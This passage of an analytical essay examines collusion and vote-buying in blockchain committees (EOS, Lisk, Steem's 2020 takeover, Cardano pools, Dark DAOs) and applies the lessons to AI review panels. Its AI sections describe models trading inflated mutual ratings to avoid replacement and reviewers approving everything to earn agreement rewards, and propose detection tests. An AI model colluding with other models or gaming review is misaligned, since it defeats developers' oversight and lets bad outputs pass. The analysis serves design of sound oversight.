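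The last step was to search for larger alliances. If a candidate is simply popular, its supporters mostly don't vote for each other, so a diagram of the votes looks like a star. In a vote-trading ring, the supporters also vote for one another, forming a near-clique, in which almost every possible pair is linked. With 20 supporters, a perfect star has 20 links and a complete clique has 210.

For each candidate, Liu and colleagues counted its neighbours, N, and all the links among the candidate and those neighbours, E. Across the whole network, E tends to follow CNᵅ, where C and α are constants fitted to the data and α lies between 1 (stars) and 2 (cliques). A candidate with more links than expected received the score

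(E / CNᵅ) × log(E − CNᵅ + 1),

which is high when the excess is large both in proportion and in absolute number. They took the 60 highest-scoring accounts in near-cliques and rebuilt the network using only the candidates around them. They then weighted each link by how often, how long and with how much stake one account had voted for the other. A standard program for finding communities divided the result into 11 suspect groups.

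Liu and colleagues found that these groups included 24 of the 26 accounts that news reports had linked to mutual voting in 2018. This is limited evidence, because the rebuilt network held 334 of the 615 registered candidates and would have included about 14 of the 26 by chance. Prominent producers with many links were also more likely than others to be included.

Better evidence is that 14 of the 24 reported accounts were in one group of 41 accounts that also included Huobi's. If the 24 had been spread evenly across the network, only about three would have been in a group of that size. The public votes therefore support the reports of a voting bloc around Huobi. They cannot support the claim that its members had made a deal, because the reports and the search both relied on who voted for whom.

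The largest group had 105 accounts, of which 102 had machine-like names that began with "hayd" or "g44t" and ended in "ge". Those 102 may well belong to one owner too. The remaining groups could contain business partners, companies from the same country, or producers who trust each other's work. Collusion is hard to prove because the record does not include what any of them said in private. Proving that the members of such a system are not secretly colluding is even harder, and DSHR's Blog argues that it is impossible.

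Liu and colleagues suggested allowing each holder fewer votes, or reducing the weight of each vote when a holder backs several candidates. Clark was more concerned about producers who vote only for themselves, and made nearly the opposite proposal, to give longer lists more weight. In one version, a vote for b candidates would keep sin(π/2 × b/30) of its normal weight, so backing one candidate would leave 5% and backing 21 would leave 89%. This would push every producer to vote for others, and producers would then have a reason to choose those who will vote for them in return.

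### Lisk's coalitions and the vote-locking reform

Under Lisk's old rule, each account could cast 101 full-weight votes, as many as there were seats, so the members of a coalition large enough to fill the entire committee could all vote for one another. On EOS, by contrast, Liu's largest suspect groups had more members than any one account could vote for.

Many coalitions also put pressure on ordinary voters by paying a share of their income only to holders who voted for every member. *Change to 20 vote per account* (Lisk Central America, 2019) reproduces a comment describing a coalition called Elite, which offered a bonus to holders who backed all its members and none from a rival group, Sherwood. Large accounts also made deals across coalition lines. Lisk Central America, itself a delegate waiting for a seat, blamed these deals for a gap of 25 million coins between the first and last seats,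 which left only the bottom few delegates at risk of losing theirs.

Gagnebin made the case for reform on behalf of Lisk's researchers in *Introduce vote locking periods and new vote weight definition*. A newcomer with the support of 5% of all coins might still fail to win a seat. Somebody who owned 41% of the supply, however, could replace all 101 delegates, because they could put the full 41% behind each of 101 candidates. That was presumably more support than even the most popular sitting delegate had. Lisk's first reform proposal called the danger of such a takeover "more of theoretical nature", whereas the coalitions already existed.

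The Lisk community considered several changes to the number of votes per account. Lisk Central America wanted 20, which would keep any one coalition to about a fifth of the seats. Lisk's researchers replied that a group of 20 would still gain by trading votes, and that a larger coalition could tell its supporters how to spread theirs. Another proposal was to raise the number to 131, so that holders could support newcomers without giving up payments from sitting delegates. Critics expected coalitions to respond by recruiting 30 more members. The researchers first proposed one vote per account, but this would have forced anyone who wanted to support two delegates to open two accounts.

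The final design lets an account support up to ten delegates but makes it lock separate coins behind each. Holders can withdraw a vote at any time and get the coins back about five and a half hours later. Delegates must wait 30 days to recover coins that they have locked behind themselves. Lisk defines a delegate's weight as

min(10 × self-vote, all votes received),

where the self-vote is the amount the delegate has locked behind itself, and also counts towards the votes received. A delegate with 200 coins of its own and 3,000 from others has received 3,200, but only 2,000 count.

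Gagnebin argued that trading votes "should essentially disappear as it gives no mathematical advantage". The cap makes trading slightly harmful, because it limits a delegate's weight to ten times the coins it votes for itself. A delegate that votes 100 coins for itself can have a weight of up to 1,000. If two such delegates each move 50 coins to the other, each still gets 100 coins' worth of votes from the two of them, but each one's cap falls to 500. A delegate with more total support than that would lose weight by trading.

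### Whether large holders replace coalitions

When the researchers proposed one vote per account, the main objection was that rich individuals would replace the coalitions. Lisk Central America predicted that the committee would become little more than a list of the 101 largest wallets, with investors or exchanges controlling many seats each. Other critics in the Lisk community thought that coalition members would pool their coins and act as one large holder. They also saw the high barrier to entry as protection because it kept out attackers with only modest holdings. These objections apply equally to the final design, which also counts each coin once.

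Lisk's researchers answered that the new rule would give each group seats in proportion to its stake. Small holders who together owned 20% of the voting coins could fill at least 20 of the 101 seats, whereas under the old rule a richer coalition could leave them with none. An attacker with 41% of the voting coins would get about 41 seats instead of all 101.

Yet 41 seats would be more than enough to stop blocks from becoming final, which takes only 34. Under the old rule, a holder with 34% of the voting coins would win no seats if the other 66% agreed on a full list of 101 candidates. Under the new rule, that holder could secure about 34 seats and stop the chain, and the others could not vote them out. The reform makes a complete takeover much harder, but it lets a large minority obstruct the chain. The cap does little to prevent this, because a rich holder can easily afford the required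 self-vote. It is more likely to limit a trusted delegate who has little money.

Solana, a newer blockchain, offers some current evidence on large holders because each coin there also supports only one validator. It has no fixed committee, and a validator's power grows with the stake behind it. In *Does Delegation Deliver?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) studied Solana from December 2024 to March 2026. They found that, of the roughly half a million accounts that delegated stake, between 10 and 17 controlled a third of it, enough to block the network's decisions. Some of those accounts belonged to exchanges or pools that invest other people's coins, and some to programmes that deliberately spread stake among smaller validators, so the figures measure control over where stake goes rather than ownership.

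Clark found that the 20 largest voters cast 35% of the votes under EOS's approval voting, so the two chains look about equally concentrated. The comparison is rough, because one figure covers only the coins that voted and the other covers all staked coins. Still, it suggests that counting each coin once limits what large holders can gain from each other without reducing their holdings. Large holders probably did matter under the new rule, as the critics said they would, but they had also mattered under the old one.

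Lisk introduced the reform in August 2021 and promised "no more cartels". The reform discarded all existing votes, so every delegate had to win support again. No published study appears to have measured whether the coalitions came back, how many seats the largest holders won, or whether delegates kept trading votes, so only the arithmetic supports the promise. Lisk now describes itself as a layer 2 blockchain, which runs on top of Ethereum, so researchers would have to use the old chain's records to find out.

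### When panel members rate one another

The members of a panel like Cohere's have nothing to trade, because they have no say in who serves on it. Vote-trading becomes possible if a developer lets members score each other's reliability and uses the scores to decide which members to keep or replace, or whose verdicts should count for more. A model loses nothing by giving another a generous score, just as a voter on EOS loses nothing by casting an extra vote.

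Suppose five models rate each other from 1 to 10, and the developer regularly replaces the one with the lowest average. All five deserve a 7. If two of them give each other 10 and rate the rest honestly, their averages rise to 7.75 while the other three stay at 7. The developer then replaces one of the three honest models.

Lisk's remedy does not carry over directly to a panel of models. Suppose each model must divide exactly 28 points among the other four. The two allies give each other 10 and split the other 18 equally among the remaining three. The allies still average 7.75, but the other three now fall to 6.5, so trading gives the allies a bigger lead than before. On Lisk, a delegate that supported a partner had to give up votes it could have cast for itself, but a model that cannot rate itself only gives up points that would have gone to its competitors. Allowing self-ratings would restore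 the trade-off, but every self-interested model would then give itself all its points, which would make the ratings useless.

Testing members on cases with known answers, where such cases exist, is a safer way to decide who stays. If the developer has to rely on ratings, it can keep them secret from the members. EOS producers could check the ledger to see whether a partner had voted for them as agreed, but a model that never sees its ratings cannot check which members rated it highly. Secrecy works less well when the members are operators, because they can show each other their records outside the system.

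High mutual ratings would be as ambiguous as mutual votes on EOS, especially because judges tend to favour models similar to themselves. But a developer can run an experiment that Liu and Clark could not, by showing one model a falsely low rating from another and checking whether the first lowers its rating of the second in response. That rating should fall if the model is trading high ratings, but stay about the same if it simply prefers answers that resemble its own.

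## Reward sharing and the purchase of votes

Producers can trade votes with each other. They can also pay in coins, because a seat earns an income that its holder can share. Reward sharing takes three forms, which differ in who pays, what the money buys and what keeps the parties to the bargain.

| Payment | Who pays | What it buys | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payouts to voters | a committee member | votes | the member checks the ledger; unpaid voters leave |
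| Payments between members | a member or candidate short of votes | the support of a large holder | either side can stop at any time |
| Division by protocol | the blockchain's software, from the member's income | participation, and votes for members who keep little | the software |

### Payouts to voters

Lisk's protocol paid delegates for producing blocks and paid voters nothing, so delegates began to offer voters a share. *Introduce reward sharing mechanism*, a later proposal for Lisk by Koumoutsos, describes how delegates advertised their terms outside the protocol and sent each voter's share themselves, with a fee on every transfer. Voters had no guarantee of receiving anything, but they could withdraw their votes from a delegate that stopped paying.

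These payouts favoured sitting delegates, since a candidate without a seat had little income to share. Coalitions could also attach conditions, as Elite did with its bonus for holders who backed all its members. Suppose 30 delegates each pay a voter one coin a month. A voter who drops one of them for a newcomer loses one coin a month, or all 30 if the delegates pay only voters who back the whole group.

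Limiting each account to one vote would not necessarily have ended such conditions. cc001 (2019), in *Change to 131 votes per account*, argued that a coalition could tell each voter which member to support in return for payment. cc001 also expected voters with a single vote to choose whichever delegate shared the most, which would leave delegates with little money or reason to buy good hardware or do other work for the network.

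In December 2018, the EOS producer Starteos openly offered to share its income with holders who made it their proxy. *Democratic Values* (Golstein, 2018) reports that it promised them "continuous and stable EOS revenue" and a chance to win more on a slot-machine game. Starteos said it wanted to encourage voting. As a proxy, it could have used one of each holder's 30 votes for itself and offered the other 29 to producers willing to support it in return, though Golstein does not report that it offered such a trade.

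Opinions differ on whether such payouts are corrupt. Koumoutsos saw shared rewards as a way to get more people to vote and to lock up more coins, which makes the network harder to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave Lisk as an example of bribery, according to Finance Magnates' *Vitalik Buterin*. Both can be right, since a payout can bring in people who would not otherwise vote while giving them a reason to ignore how well a delegate does the job.

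### Why a small holder sells

A small holder can gain by selling a vote even if the result harms every voter. Buterin's *Votes as buy orders* gives an example with 1,000 voters. An attacker wants to pass a decision from which the attacker would gain 20,000 points and each voter would lose 100. Each voter has a 1% chance of casting the deciding vote, and the attacker offers 5 points for each vote in favour.

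By accepting, a voter gains 5 points for certain and adds 1 point (1% of 100) to their own expected loss. This leaves the voter 4 points better off and the other 999 voters 999 points worse off in total. If everyone reasons this way, the attacker spends 5,000 points to gain 20,000, and each voter gains 5 points and loses 100.

In general, if h is the harm to one voter and q is that voter's chance of deciding the result, the voter gains by selling whenever the bribe exceeds q × h. The attacker in the example could therefore have offered just over 1 point. Another participant in the discussion of Buterin's proposal pointed out that q depends on how other voters act. A voter who expects everyone else to sell has almost no chance of deciding the result, so even a tiny bribe is worth taking. The same reasoning applies to a holder who receives a steady payout from a bad committee and bears only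 a small fraction of the damage.

A payment can work as a bribe without looking like one. Buterin describes an exchange that pays interest on customers' coins and votes with them for its own benefit. The customers may see the interest as an ordinary return on savings.

Buterin's remedy would make voters individually liable. If a proposal passed, anyone who voted for it would have to offer for a week to buy coins from its opponents at 80% of the earlier price. A critic replied that a proposal could still take up to 20% of an organisation's money before it became worthwhile to sell at that price.

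If small holders were as calculating as the example assumes, bribery should be widespread. The Defiant's *Vitalik critiques governance* reports that Buterin acknowledged there had been few outright cases, but thought this had given cryptocurrency communities a false sense of security. Payouts like Lisk's may be one reason for the small number, since a member who can openly share income with voters has less need to bribe them secretly.

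### Payments between members

The unverified Huobi spreadsheet also listed payments between producers, which Huobi denied. News reports disagreed about the terms. According to CryptoGlobe's *EOS Block Producers Are Colluding, Receiving Payoffs and Mutual Voting* (2018), Huobi allegedly voted for three candidates in exchange for "170, 150, and 50% of the returns respectively". According to EtherWorld's *EOS indemnity exposed by accidental leakage*, one candidate instead kept 170 EOS and another kept 150, with Huobi taking the rest of their income, while the third split its income equally with Huobi.

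EtherWorld put Huobi's total gain from these arrangements at 1,116 EOS a day, a third more than the 833 EOS that Huobi's own seat paid. If the money came only from these three candidates, EtherWorld's account fits the total better. If Huobi had received fixed fees of 170 and 150 EOS, the remaining 796 would have been half of the third candidate's income, so that candidate would have needed to earn 1,592 EOS a day, nearly twice as much as third-ranked Huobi. If the candidates kept the fixed sums instead, each would have needed to earn only about 574 EOS a day.

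According to EtherWorld, two of the candidates worked for something like a wage, and Huobi owned most of the profit from their positions. A member in Huobi's place would have good reason to keep such partners in office and little reason to report their faults. Ordinary vote-trading creates a weaker tie, because each side still relies on its own income.

The interim EOS constitution banned payment for votes, so neither side could easily have asked an arbitrator to enforce the deal. But each had a simple way to punish the other, since Huobi could move its votes and the candidates could stop paying. The votes would have been visible on the ledger, but a search of the voting record would not show the payments, which could have gone through unrelated accounts or ordinary banks.

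### Lisk's built-in commission

Koumoutsos proposed moving Lisk's payouts into the protocol. Each delegate would set a commission, c, and keep that share of every reward, r. The software would divide the rest among everyone who had locked coins behind the delegate, including the delegate. A voter who had supplied m of the delegate's V votes would receive

r(1 − c) × m / V.

If a delegate earns a reward of 100 coins, charges a 10% commission and supplied a tenth of its own votes, it receives 10 coins in commission and 9 of the remaining 90 as a voter. Someone else who supplied 1% of the votes receives 0.9 coins.

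The software would set the voters' shares aside, so a delegate could no longer break its promise to pay them. A delegate could raise its commission by at most five percentage points at a time and would have to wait about 30 days between increases, so it could not attract voters with a 5% commission and suddenly raise it to 50%.

Built-in payouts would also weaken the conditions that coalitions place on rewards, because the software pays a delegate's voters at the same rate regardless of whom else they support. A coalition could still add a private bonus. Because the formula divides by V, a delegate with many votes pays less per vote than an equally generous delegate with few, which should spread support more widely.

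Koumoutsos thought it was an advantage that voters could easily compare commissions. But a voter who compares only commissions will choose the delegate who keeps the least, and that delegate may have bad reasons for keeping so little.

### When the most generous pool is malicious

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Schneider modelled this danger in *Staking Pools on Blockchains* (2022), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research. A staking pool is a validator that takes in other people's stake and shares its rewards with them. In the model, honest holders want to earn money, while malicious holders want only to disrupt the blockchain. The model includes the cost of running a pool only for honest owners, because malicious owners would run pools at any price.

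If every pool owner keeps 20% of the rewards, a malicious owner can attract more stake by keeping 10%, since delegators cannot tell malicious owners from honest ones. Honest owners can match that offer only while they still cover their costs. As malicious owners cut their share further, honest owners close their pools and become delegators. Gersbach and colleagues prove that whenever owners can set their shares freely, malicious owners end up with all the stake.

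Delegators have no reason to refuse payment for their votes, because one person's choice makes no difference to the blockchain's safety. The result therefore holds even if the blockchain pays rewards only when it works properly.

A minimum share for owners prevents the collapse. If H is the number of honest holders and M the number of malicious ones, each with the same stake, the minimum must be greater than

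M / (H + M).

With 10 honest holders for every 4 malicious ones, the malicious share is about 29%. All owners then charge the minimum, and some honest ones can afford to stay open. A higher minimum keeps more of them open. In one set of the paper's figures with this ratio, malicious owners control about 45% of the stake when owners keep 80% of rewards, and 33% when owners keep all rewards and delegators earn nothing.

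A complete takeover this way is unlikely, because real delegators often know who runs a pool and few attackers could pay its costs forever. The model still points to a risk in Lisk's scheme, which would let a delegate set its commission at zero. Even a minimum commission is hard to enforce, because an owner can return money to delegators privately. Gersbach and colleagues suggest treating an unusually generous public offer as a sign of dishonesty.

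### Cardano's cap on large pools

Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain without a fixed committee, caps what any one pool can earn. Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues designed the scheme in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools* (2018), and it has run since July 2020. The cap, as a fraction of all coins, is 1 divided by the number of pools the designers want. That number is currently 500, so a pool earns rewards on at most 0.2% of all coins, or about 77 million ADA (Cardano's coin). If a pool grows beyond that, its delegators share the same reward among more coins and can earn more by moving to another pool.

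A cap on pools gives a large operator a reason to open another. An operator who attracts twice the capped amount earns twice as much from two pools as from one. To discourage this, the scheme adds a bonus for the operator's pledge, p, which is the operator's own stake in the pool. A pool's reward is proportional to

S + a × p × [S − p(1 − S/z)] / z,

where S is the pool's total stake or z, whichever is smaller, and a sets the strength of the bonus. For a full pool, this reduces to z + a × p. Cardano sets a at 0.3, so a full pool with no pledge earns about 77% as much as one whose operator owns all the stake. An operator who splits a pledge between two pools halves the bonus in each, which should make both less attractive to delegators than a rival with one well-backed pool.

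Brünjes and colleagues proved that the scheme has an equilibrium with exactly the target number of equal pools, but their simulations allowed each holder to run only one pool. Blockchain Technology Lab's *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano's Rewards Scheme* (2022) removed that limit in simulations with 1,000 holders and a target of ten pools. With *a* set to 0.3, ten different operators ran one pool each, but with *a* set to 0.003, one operator ran half of the ten pools.

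On the real blockchain, the scheme has not stopped operators from running several pools, even with a at 0.3. Henin (2026), in *Where stake concentrates across the pool population*, traced pools to their owners using data up to April 2026 and identified 83 operators, 71 of whom ran several pools. Together the 83 held 76.7% of the stake in pools large enough to produce blocks regularly. Participants in a debate recorded in the Cardano Parameter Committee's *Parameter Committee Triweekly* (2026) said that an earlier increase in the target number of pools had also done little to spread stake, because large pools split.

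The bonus seems too weak. Henin calculated that it is worth at most 0.68% a year on the pledged coins. Of the 48 operators with enough stake to fill at least one pool, 42 had pledged less than 2% of that stake. Some had no choice, because exchanges and companies that invest for clients cannot pledge coins they don't own. Ten such businesses held about 35% of the stake in productive pools. The simulations left them out, since every simulated operator could pledge its own coins.

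Cardano's *CIP 50*, a proposal to change the scheme, would limit operators more directly. As Henin (2026) explains, a pool would earn rewards on no more than 100 times its operator's pledge. Someone who pledged 500,000 ADA could earn rewards on at most 50 million ADA, whether in one pool or ten. The limit would work without identifying owners, but it would favour rich operators, and exchanges would have to pledge their own money.

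### Whether secret votes prevent purchase

A buyer who cannot check a vote has little reason to pay for it, because the seller could take the money and vote the other way. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) lists secret ballots among the obstacles to vote-buying in ordinary elections, along with criminal law and the risk that the buyer won't pay. Where votes are public, a simple program can protect both sides by holding the seller's coins, voting with them as the buyer wishes, and returning them with the payment. Hacking Distributed published a working version aimed at CarbonVote, a poll of Ethereum holders.

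Keeping votes secret would stop a buyer who relies on reading the ledger, but not one who controls the device that casts the vote. A Dark DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation, a group run by software) is a hidden cartel that buys votes this way. The seller installs the buyer's wallet program on a processor with a sealed area, such as Intel's SGX. Through a feature called remote attestation, the buyer can verify which program the processor is running, and so knows that the wallet will vote as instructed without having to see the vote. The seller can check that the wallet cannot steal any coins.

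A second sealed program counts the coins sellers have promised and pays the sellers after the vote. It can wait to act until it has enough coins to win, so a failed attempt may leave no trace. Even the organiser doesn't need to know how many people have joined.

Hacking Distributed described this as a design and did not report a real case. The organiser would need a licence from Intel to use SGX, and flaws in the processor could weaken the guarantees. The attack also depends on voters creating their own keys, as they do on public blockchains. Some older methods of protecting voters from coercion have a trusted party help create the keys instead.

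*Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) studies a system that keeps votes secret only until voting ends. Voters encrypt their choice of delegate, and a separate committee releases the keys at a set time. Li and Pournaras proved that outsiders learn nothing about an honest voter's choice before then if an attacker controls too few committee members to open the votes early. A voter who has taken a bribe can send the buyer proof of one vote and then replace it with another, because only the last vote counts.

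The protection has two gaps. First, the ledger shows how often each account submits a vote, so a buyer can refuse to pay anyone who submits more than once. A Dark DAO's wallet could prevent a second vote by not signing it, if the wallet held the only copy of the key. Second, everyone can read the votes after the count, so a buyer can wait until then to pay. Lisk's delegates could have kept up their regular payouts under this system.

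Li and Pournaras also simulated how secrecy affects delegates' popularity, using the ballots and survey answers of 222 voters in the Swiss town of Aarau. When choices stayed secret, the most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations. When voters could see who was popular and tended strongly to follow the crowd, the most popular delegate received 64%. Li and Pournaras assumed the strength of that tendency. The results suggest that secrecy could keep power from concentrating in a few delegates, who would be obvious targets for a buyer. But the simulations included no bribes, so they did not test whether secrecy reduces vote-buying.

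### Shared returns on AI panels

Members of an AI panel can gain from each other's approvals without exchanging money. Suppose a developer rewards two reviewers whenever their verdicts agree. If honest reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases (both right in 81%, both wrong in 1%). Reviewers who approve everything always agree, so the reward favours not checking. It also favours similar models, since shared errors count as agreement.

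GenLayer's rewards for accuracy would create the same incentive if the system measured accuracy only by what other validators decided. The game Shi and colleagues designed also tied the agents' returns together, because each agent earned points from the other's verdict.

Paying operators per approval ties their interests together in a similar way. Suppose a panel of three must be unanimous, each operator earns $1 for every output the panel approves, and 80% of outputs are sound. Each operator earns an average of 80 cents per output if all three judge correctly, and $1 if all three approve everything. One careful operator costs the other two their fees whenever it rejects an output, so they have a reason to want it replaced. Keeping verdicts secret would not help, because the operators don't need to check each other's votes. A flat fee for each review would remove the reward for approving,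 though an operator could still save money by not examining the outputs.

These predictions rest on reasoning about incentives. The experiments on mutual acceptance gave models points but did not pay their operators, so they cannot show how companies would respond to being paid for each approval. The blockchain cases show businesses sharing income to win votes, but those businesses were competing for seats rather than judging work.

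The evidence on voter payouts applies best to panels whose operators depend on other people's stake, as GenLayer's do. An operator who wanted to pass bad verdicts could attract stake by giving away most of its rewards, as the malicious owners do in the model by Gersbach and colleagues. A developer who chooses the whole panel should be harder to buy than a small coin holder, because the developer's choice decides the result. That protection is much weaker if a bad panel harms other people instead of the developer.

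Cardano's experience matters to any developer who limits how much work one operator can do, because an operator could get around the limit by registering under several names and might then hold several seats on the same panel. Cardano's software can count pools but not their owners, whereas a developer who hires operators under contract can ask who owns them.

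## Votes per voter, approval thresholds and the takeover of Steem

An attacker with enough voting weight can replace a committee's members instead of bargaining with them. On 2 March 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, removed all 20 elected witnesses on Steem in less than an hour. The stake needed for such an attack depends partly on three numbers that a chain's designers choose: the committee's size (n), the approvals a decision needs (k) and the votes each holder may cast (v).

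### The freeze

Steemit Inc., the company that launched Steem, owned about a fifth of all STEEM coins, which it had mined when the chain began. It had promised to spend them on developing Steem and not to vote with them. Sun bought the company in February 2020 and made no such promise.

The witnesses acted first, by running a new version of the software that stopped five of the company's accounts from voting, choosing a proxy, transferring coins or unstaking them. *Wolf Witness Statement* (Wolf, 2020) dates the change to 10 p.m. UTC on 23 February. According to Jeong, the witnesses prepared it secretly and expected it to lead Sun to make the promise the company had made.

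The Steem community's *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* called the freeze temporary and reversible but set no end date. In the comments, one reader asked why the witnesses had blocked transfers if they were worried about voting. A supporter answered that the company could otherwise unstake its coins, move them and vote from new accounts. Steem releases unstaked coins in 13 weekly instalments, but the supporter thought even one instalment would carry enormous influence.

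Whether the freeze was collusion depends on whom the witnesses were supposed to serve. They secretly agreed to block the votes of the holder most able to remove them, then invited anyone who disagreed to vote for other witnesses, which that holder could no longer do. But they were also enforcing a public promise that other holders had relied on for years. Either way, a committee that can freeze accounts has some power to decide who can vote on its members.

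### The takeover in 44 minutes

Li, Palanisamy and colleagues reconstructed the attack from the blockchain's records. In the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth $7,469,573, and those three and six others assigned their voting weight to a single proxy. Over the next eight minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had previously had almost no support. Under approval voting, each candidate received the proxy's full weight, and all 20 won seats. The old witnesses kept nearly all their votes but dropped 20 places in the ranking.

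In the last nine minutes, the new witnesses approved a version of the software that lifted the freeze. The company immediately used its coins to vote for the witnesses who had unfrozen them.

Much of the voting weight came from coins that exchanges held for their customers. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reported that Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked more than 42 million of these coins in total. Customers could wait up to 13 weeks to get them back.

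Sun defended the takeover as a rescue from "malicious hackers" who had frozen his property, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a regular upgrade. Huobi said it had acted on a warning that Steem was at immediate risk of attack. Both exchanges denied taking payment and withdrew their votes after the community protested.

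Vitalik Buterin nevertheless called the takeover a "de facto bribe attack", because the exchanges had gained their customers' votes by offering convenience, much as the exchange in his example gained votes by paying interest.

The $7.5 million was the value of the coins staked, not money that Sun spent, so it is a poor measure of what the attack cost him. *Proof-of-Stake In Practice* (2020), another post on DSHR's Blog, argues that the takeover brought no immediate profit, but that lasting control of the chain was worth far more than the cost of staking.

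Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, found eight accounts that began voting in exactly the same new way that day. They included the three exchanges and three accounts covered by the freeze. Seven of the eight had never voted before, and the eighth had not voted since 2016. Other users knew who owned these accounts and that the accounts held large amounts of STEEM, but widely regarded the owners as neutral.

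A committee's security depends partly on coins that nobody votes with, which are easy to overlook. Li, Xu and Duan (2023), in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*, found that holders had staked only about half of the coins on EOS, Steem and TRON. On Steem, the staked share rose from about 50% to 65% in the month of the takeover. They suggest that the takeover used the extra 15% of the supply, though some of the increase may have come from holders who staked coins to resist it.

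### The resistance and the split

On the day of the takeover, a prominent Steem user posted instructions for fighting back. Holders were asked either to make that user their proxy or to vote for the candidates ranked 22nd to 42nd, and to use all 30 of their votes. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues counted nearly 40,000 changes of vote or proxy made within a day, about a hundred times the usual number. Ten days after the takeover, every recommended candidate ranked in the top 25, while most of the others had lost support.

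Because a rule change needed 17 approvals, the old witnesses had to win back only four of the 20 elected seats to block further changes. CoinDesk's *Steem Community Mobilizes Popular Vote in Battle With Justin Sun* reports that they soon did. Two of the returning witnesses each had the support of more than 10,000 accounts, while the most popular of Sun's witnesses had 51. Sun's side stayed competitive because Steem weights votes by the number of coins behind them.

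Four seats were enough to block Sun, but restoring the freeze would have taken 17. On 20 March 2020 the old witnesses and many users left for Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain that excluded the company's coins. Jeong reports that the witnesses who took over Steem passed a change that seized coins from some of their predecessors.

Li, Xu and colleagues credited each block to the voters who had elected its producer, then counted the fewest voters who together accounted for half of all blocks. On Steem, that number fell from 49 before the takeover to 2 on the day of the takeover. It had risen to 14 by the time of the split, and afterwards it was 5 on Steem and 29 on Hive. The users who moved to Hive escaped Sun's control, but half of Hive's blocks still depended on fewer voters than half of Steem's had before the takeover.

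### Deriving the takeover resistance coefficient

Jeong modelled this kind of attack as a game. A defender with a fixed stake votes first, then an attacker sees those votes and buys just enough stake to win the k seats needed to pass any proposal. Ties go to the attacker. The takeover resistance coefficient is the least stake the attacker needs, divided by the defender's stake.

The attacker should spread its support equally over exactly k candidates. Supporting more would waste votes on seats it doesn't need. If one of the k had less support than the others, the defender could beat that candidate and leave the attacker one seat short.

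The defender needs only n − k + 1 seats to block a proposal, so it should spread its support equally over that many candidates. If one of them had less support than the rest, the attacker could win the last seat it needs by beating that candidate.

Suppose a holder with stake S supports m candidates equally under approval voting. If v is at least m, every coin can support all of them, and each receives S. If v is smaller, each coin can support only v of the m. The holder must then divide the coins among several accounts that vote for different candidates, and each candidate receives S × v / m. A single expression covers both cases:

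S × v / max(m, v).

The attacker, with stake α, wins as soon as its k candidates match the n − k + 1 candidates of a defender with stake δ:

α × v / max(k, v) = δ × v / max(n − k + 1, v).

Cancelling v and rearranging gives Jeong's formula:

α / δ = max(k, v) / max(n − k + 1, v).

In a committee of three that needs two approvals, the coefficient is 1 whether holders have one, two or three votes each. Each side needs two seats. If the defender has 100 coins and holders have two or three votes, the defender can give 100 to each of its two candidates, and the attacker needs 100 coins to match them. If holders have one vote, both sides must split their coins. The defender can then give each candidate only 50, so the attacker needs 50 for each of its own two, which is again 100 in total.

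The same is true of any committee with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority. In that case, k and n − k + 1 both equal (n + 1)/2. Both sides need the same number of seats, so a limit on votes weakens them equally.

### Why four votes would have protected Steem better than 30

On Steem, an attacker needs 17 seats and a defender needs only 4, but the defender gains no advantage from this because each holder can vote for up to 30 candidates with their full stake. An attacker with as much stake as the defender can therefore match the defender's votes in all 17 contests. The coefficient is 30/30, or 1.

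With four votes per holder, the defender can put its full stake behind each of four candidates. The attacker must split its votes among 17, so it needs 17/4, or 4.25, times as much stake. Lowering the limit below four doesn't increase this ratio, because it weakens both sides in the same proportion. The highest coefficient a chain can reach is k / (n − k + 1), which it reaches when v is no higher than n − k + 1.

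| Chain | Seats to control (k) | Seats to block (n − k + 1) | Coefficient under its own rule | Best coefficient | Most votes that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steem | 17 | 4 | 1 | 4.25 | 4 |
| EOS | 15 | 7 | 1 | 2.14 | 7 |
| TRON | 19 | 9 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 9 |
| Lisk, before its reform | 68 | 34 | 1 | 2 | 34 |

These figures leave out Steem's rotating seat. Lisk's reform, which made each coin count only once, would have raised Lisk's coefficient from 1 to 2.

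Li, Palanisamy and colleagues derived the same formula, without assuming a particular voting rule, by working out how far each side can multiply its stake. Their table gives TRON a current coefficient of 1, which conflicts with their method. TRON uses cumulative voting, in which neither side can use a coin twice, so the coefficient should be 19/9, or 2.11. A value of 1 would be right only if TRON let each holder cast 30 full-weight votes. If a rule change needs 18 approvals, as TRON's documentation states, the coefficient for changing the rules is 18/10, or 1.8.

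Li, Xu and colleagues suggested that Steem could limit each holder to one vote. Jeong's formula shows that allowing four votes each would protect Steem just as well and let holders express more of their preferences.

The formula assumes that both sides can divide their coins precisely, which Li, Palanisamy and colleagues acknowledge would be difficult for a crowd of volunteers. With four votes each, supporters of an attack on Steem would need to form at least five groups, each with its own list of candidates, to cover 17 seats. Defenders could all follow one list of four. Five equal groups of attackers would together need five times the defenders' stake, instead of 4.25 times.

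### Tests on real votes

Real holders rarely vote as the model recommends. Li, Palanisamy and colleagues examined votes on EOS, Steem and TRON over the two years to July 2020. Nearly half of EOS voters supported fewer than five candidates, and more than half of Steem voters supported fewer than three, whereas an attacker would use every vote that helped. But these are shares of accounts rather than coins, and Clark found that most of the voting stake on EOS belonged to holders who supported 20 or more candidates.

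They also tested how each chain would fare if nobody organised a defence. For each day, they calculated how much stake an attacker would need to give k candidates as much support as the candidate ranked n − k + 1. They then repeated the calculation under other voting rules. When a rule allowed fewer votes, they assumed that holders would drop their most recent choices first.

Reducing the number of votes per voter makes the attacker spread its stake more thinly, but it also takes support away from the sitting members. Which effect is larger depends on whether voters would keep the same candidates.

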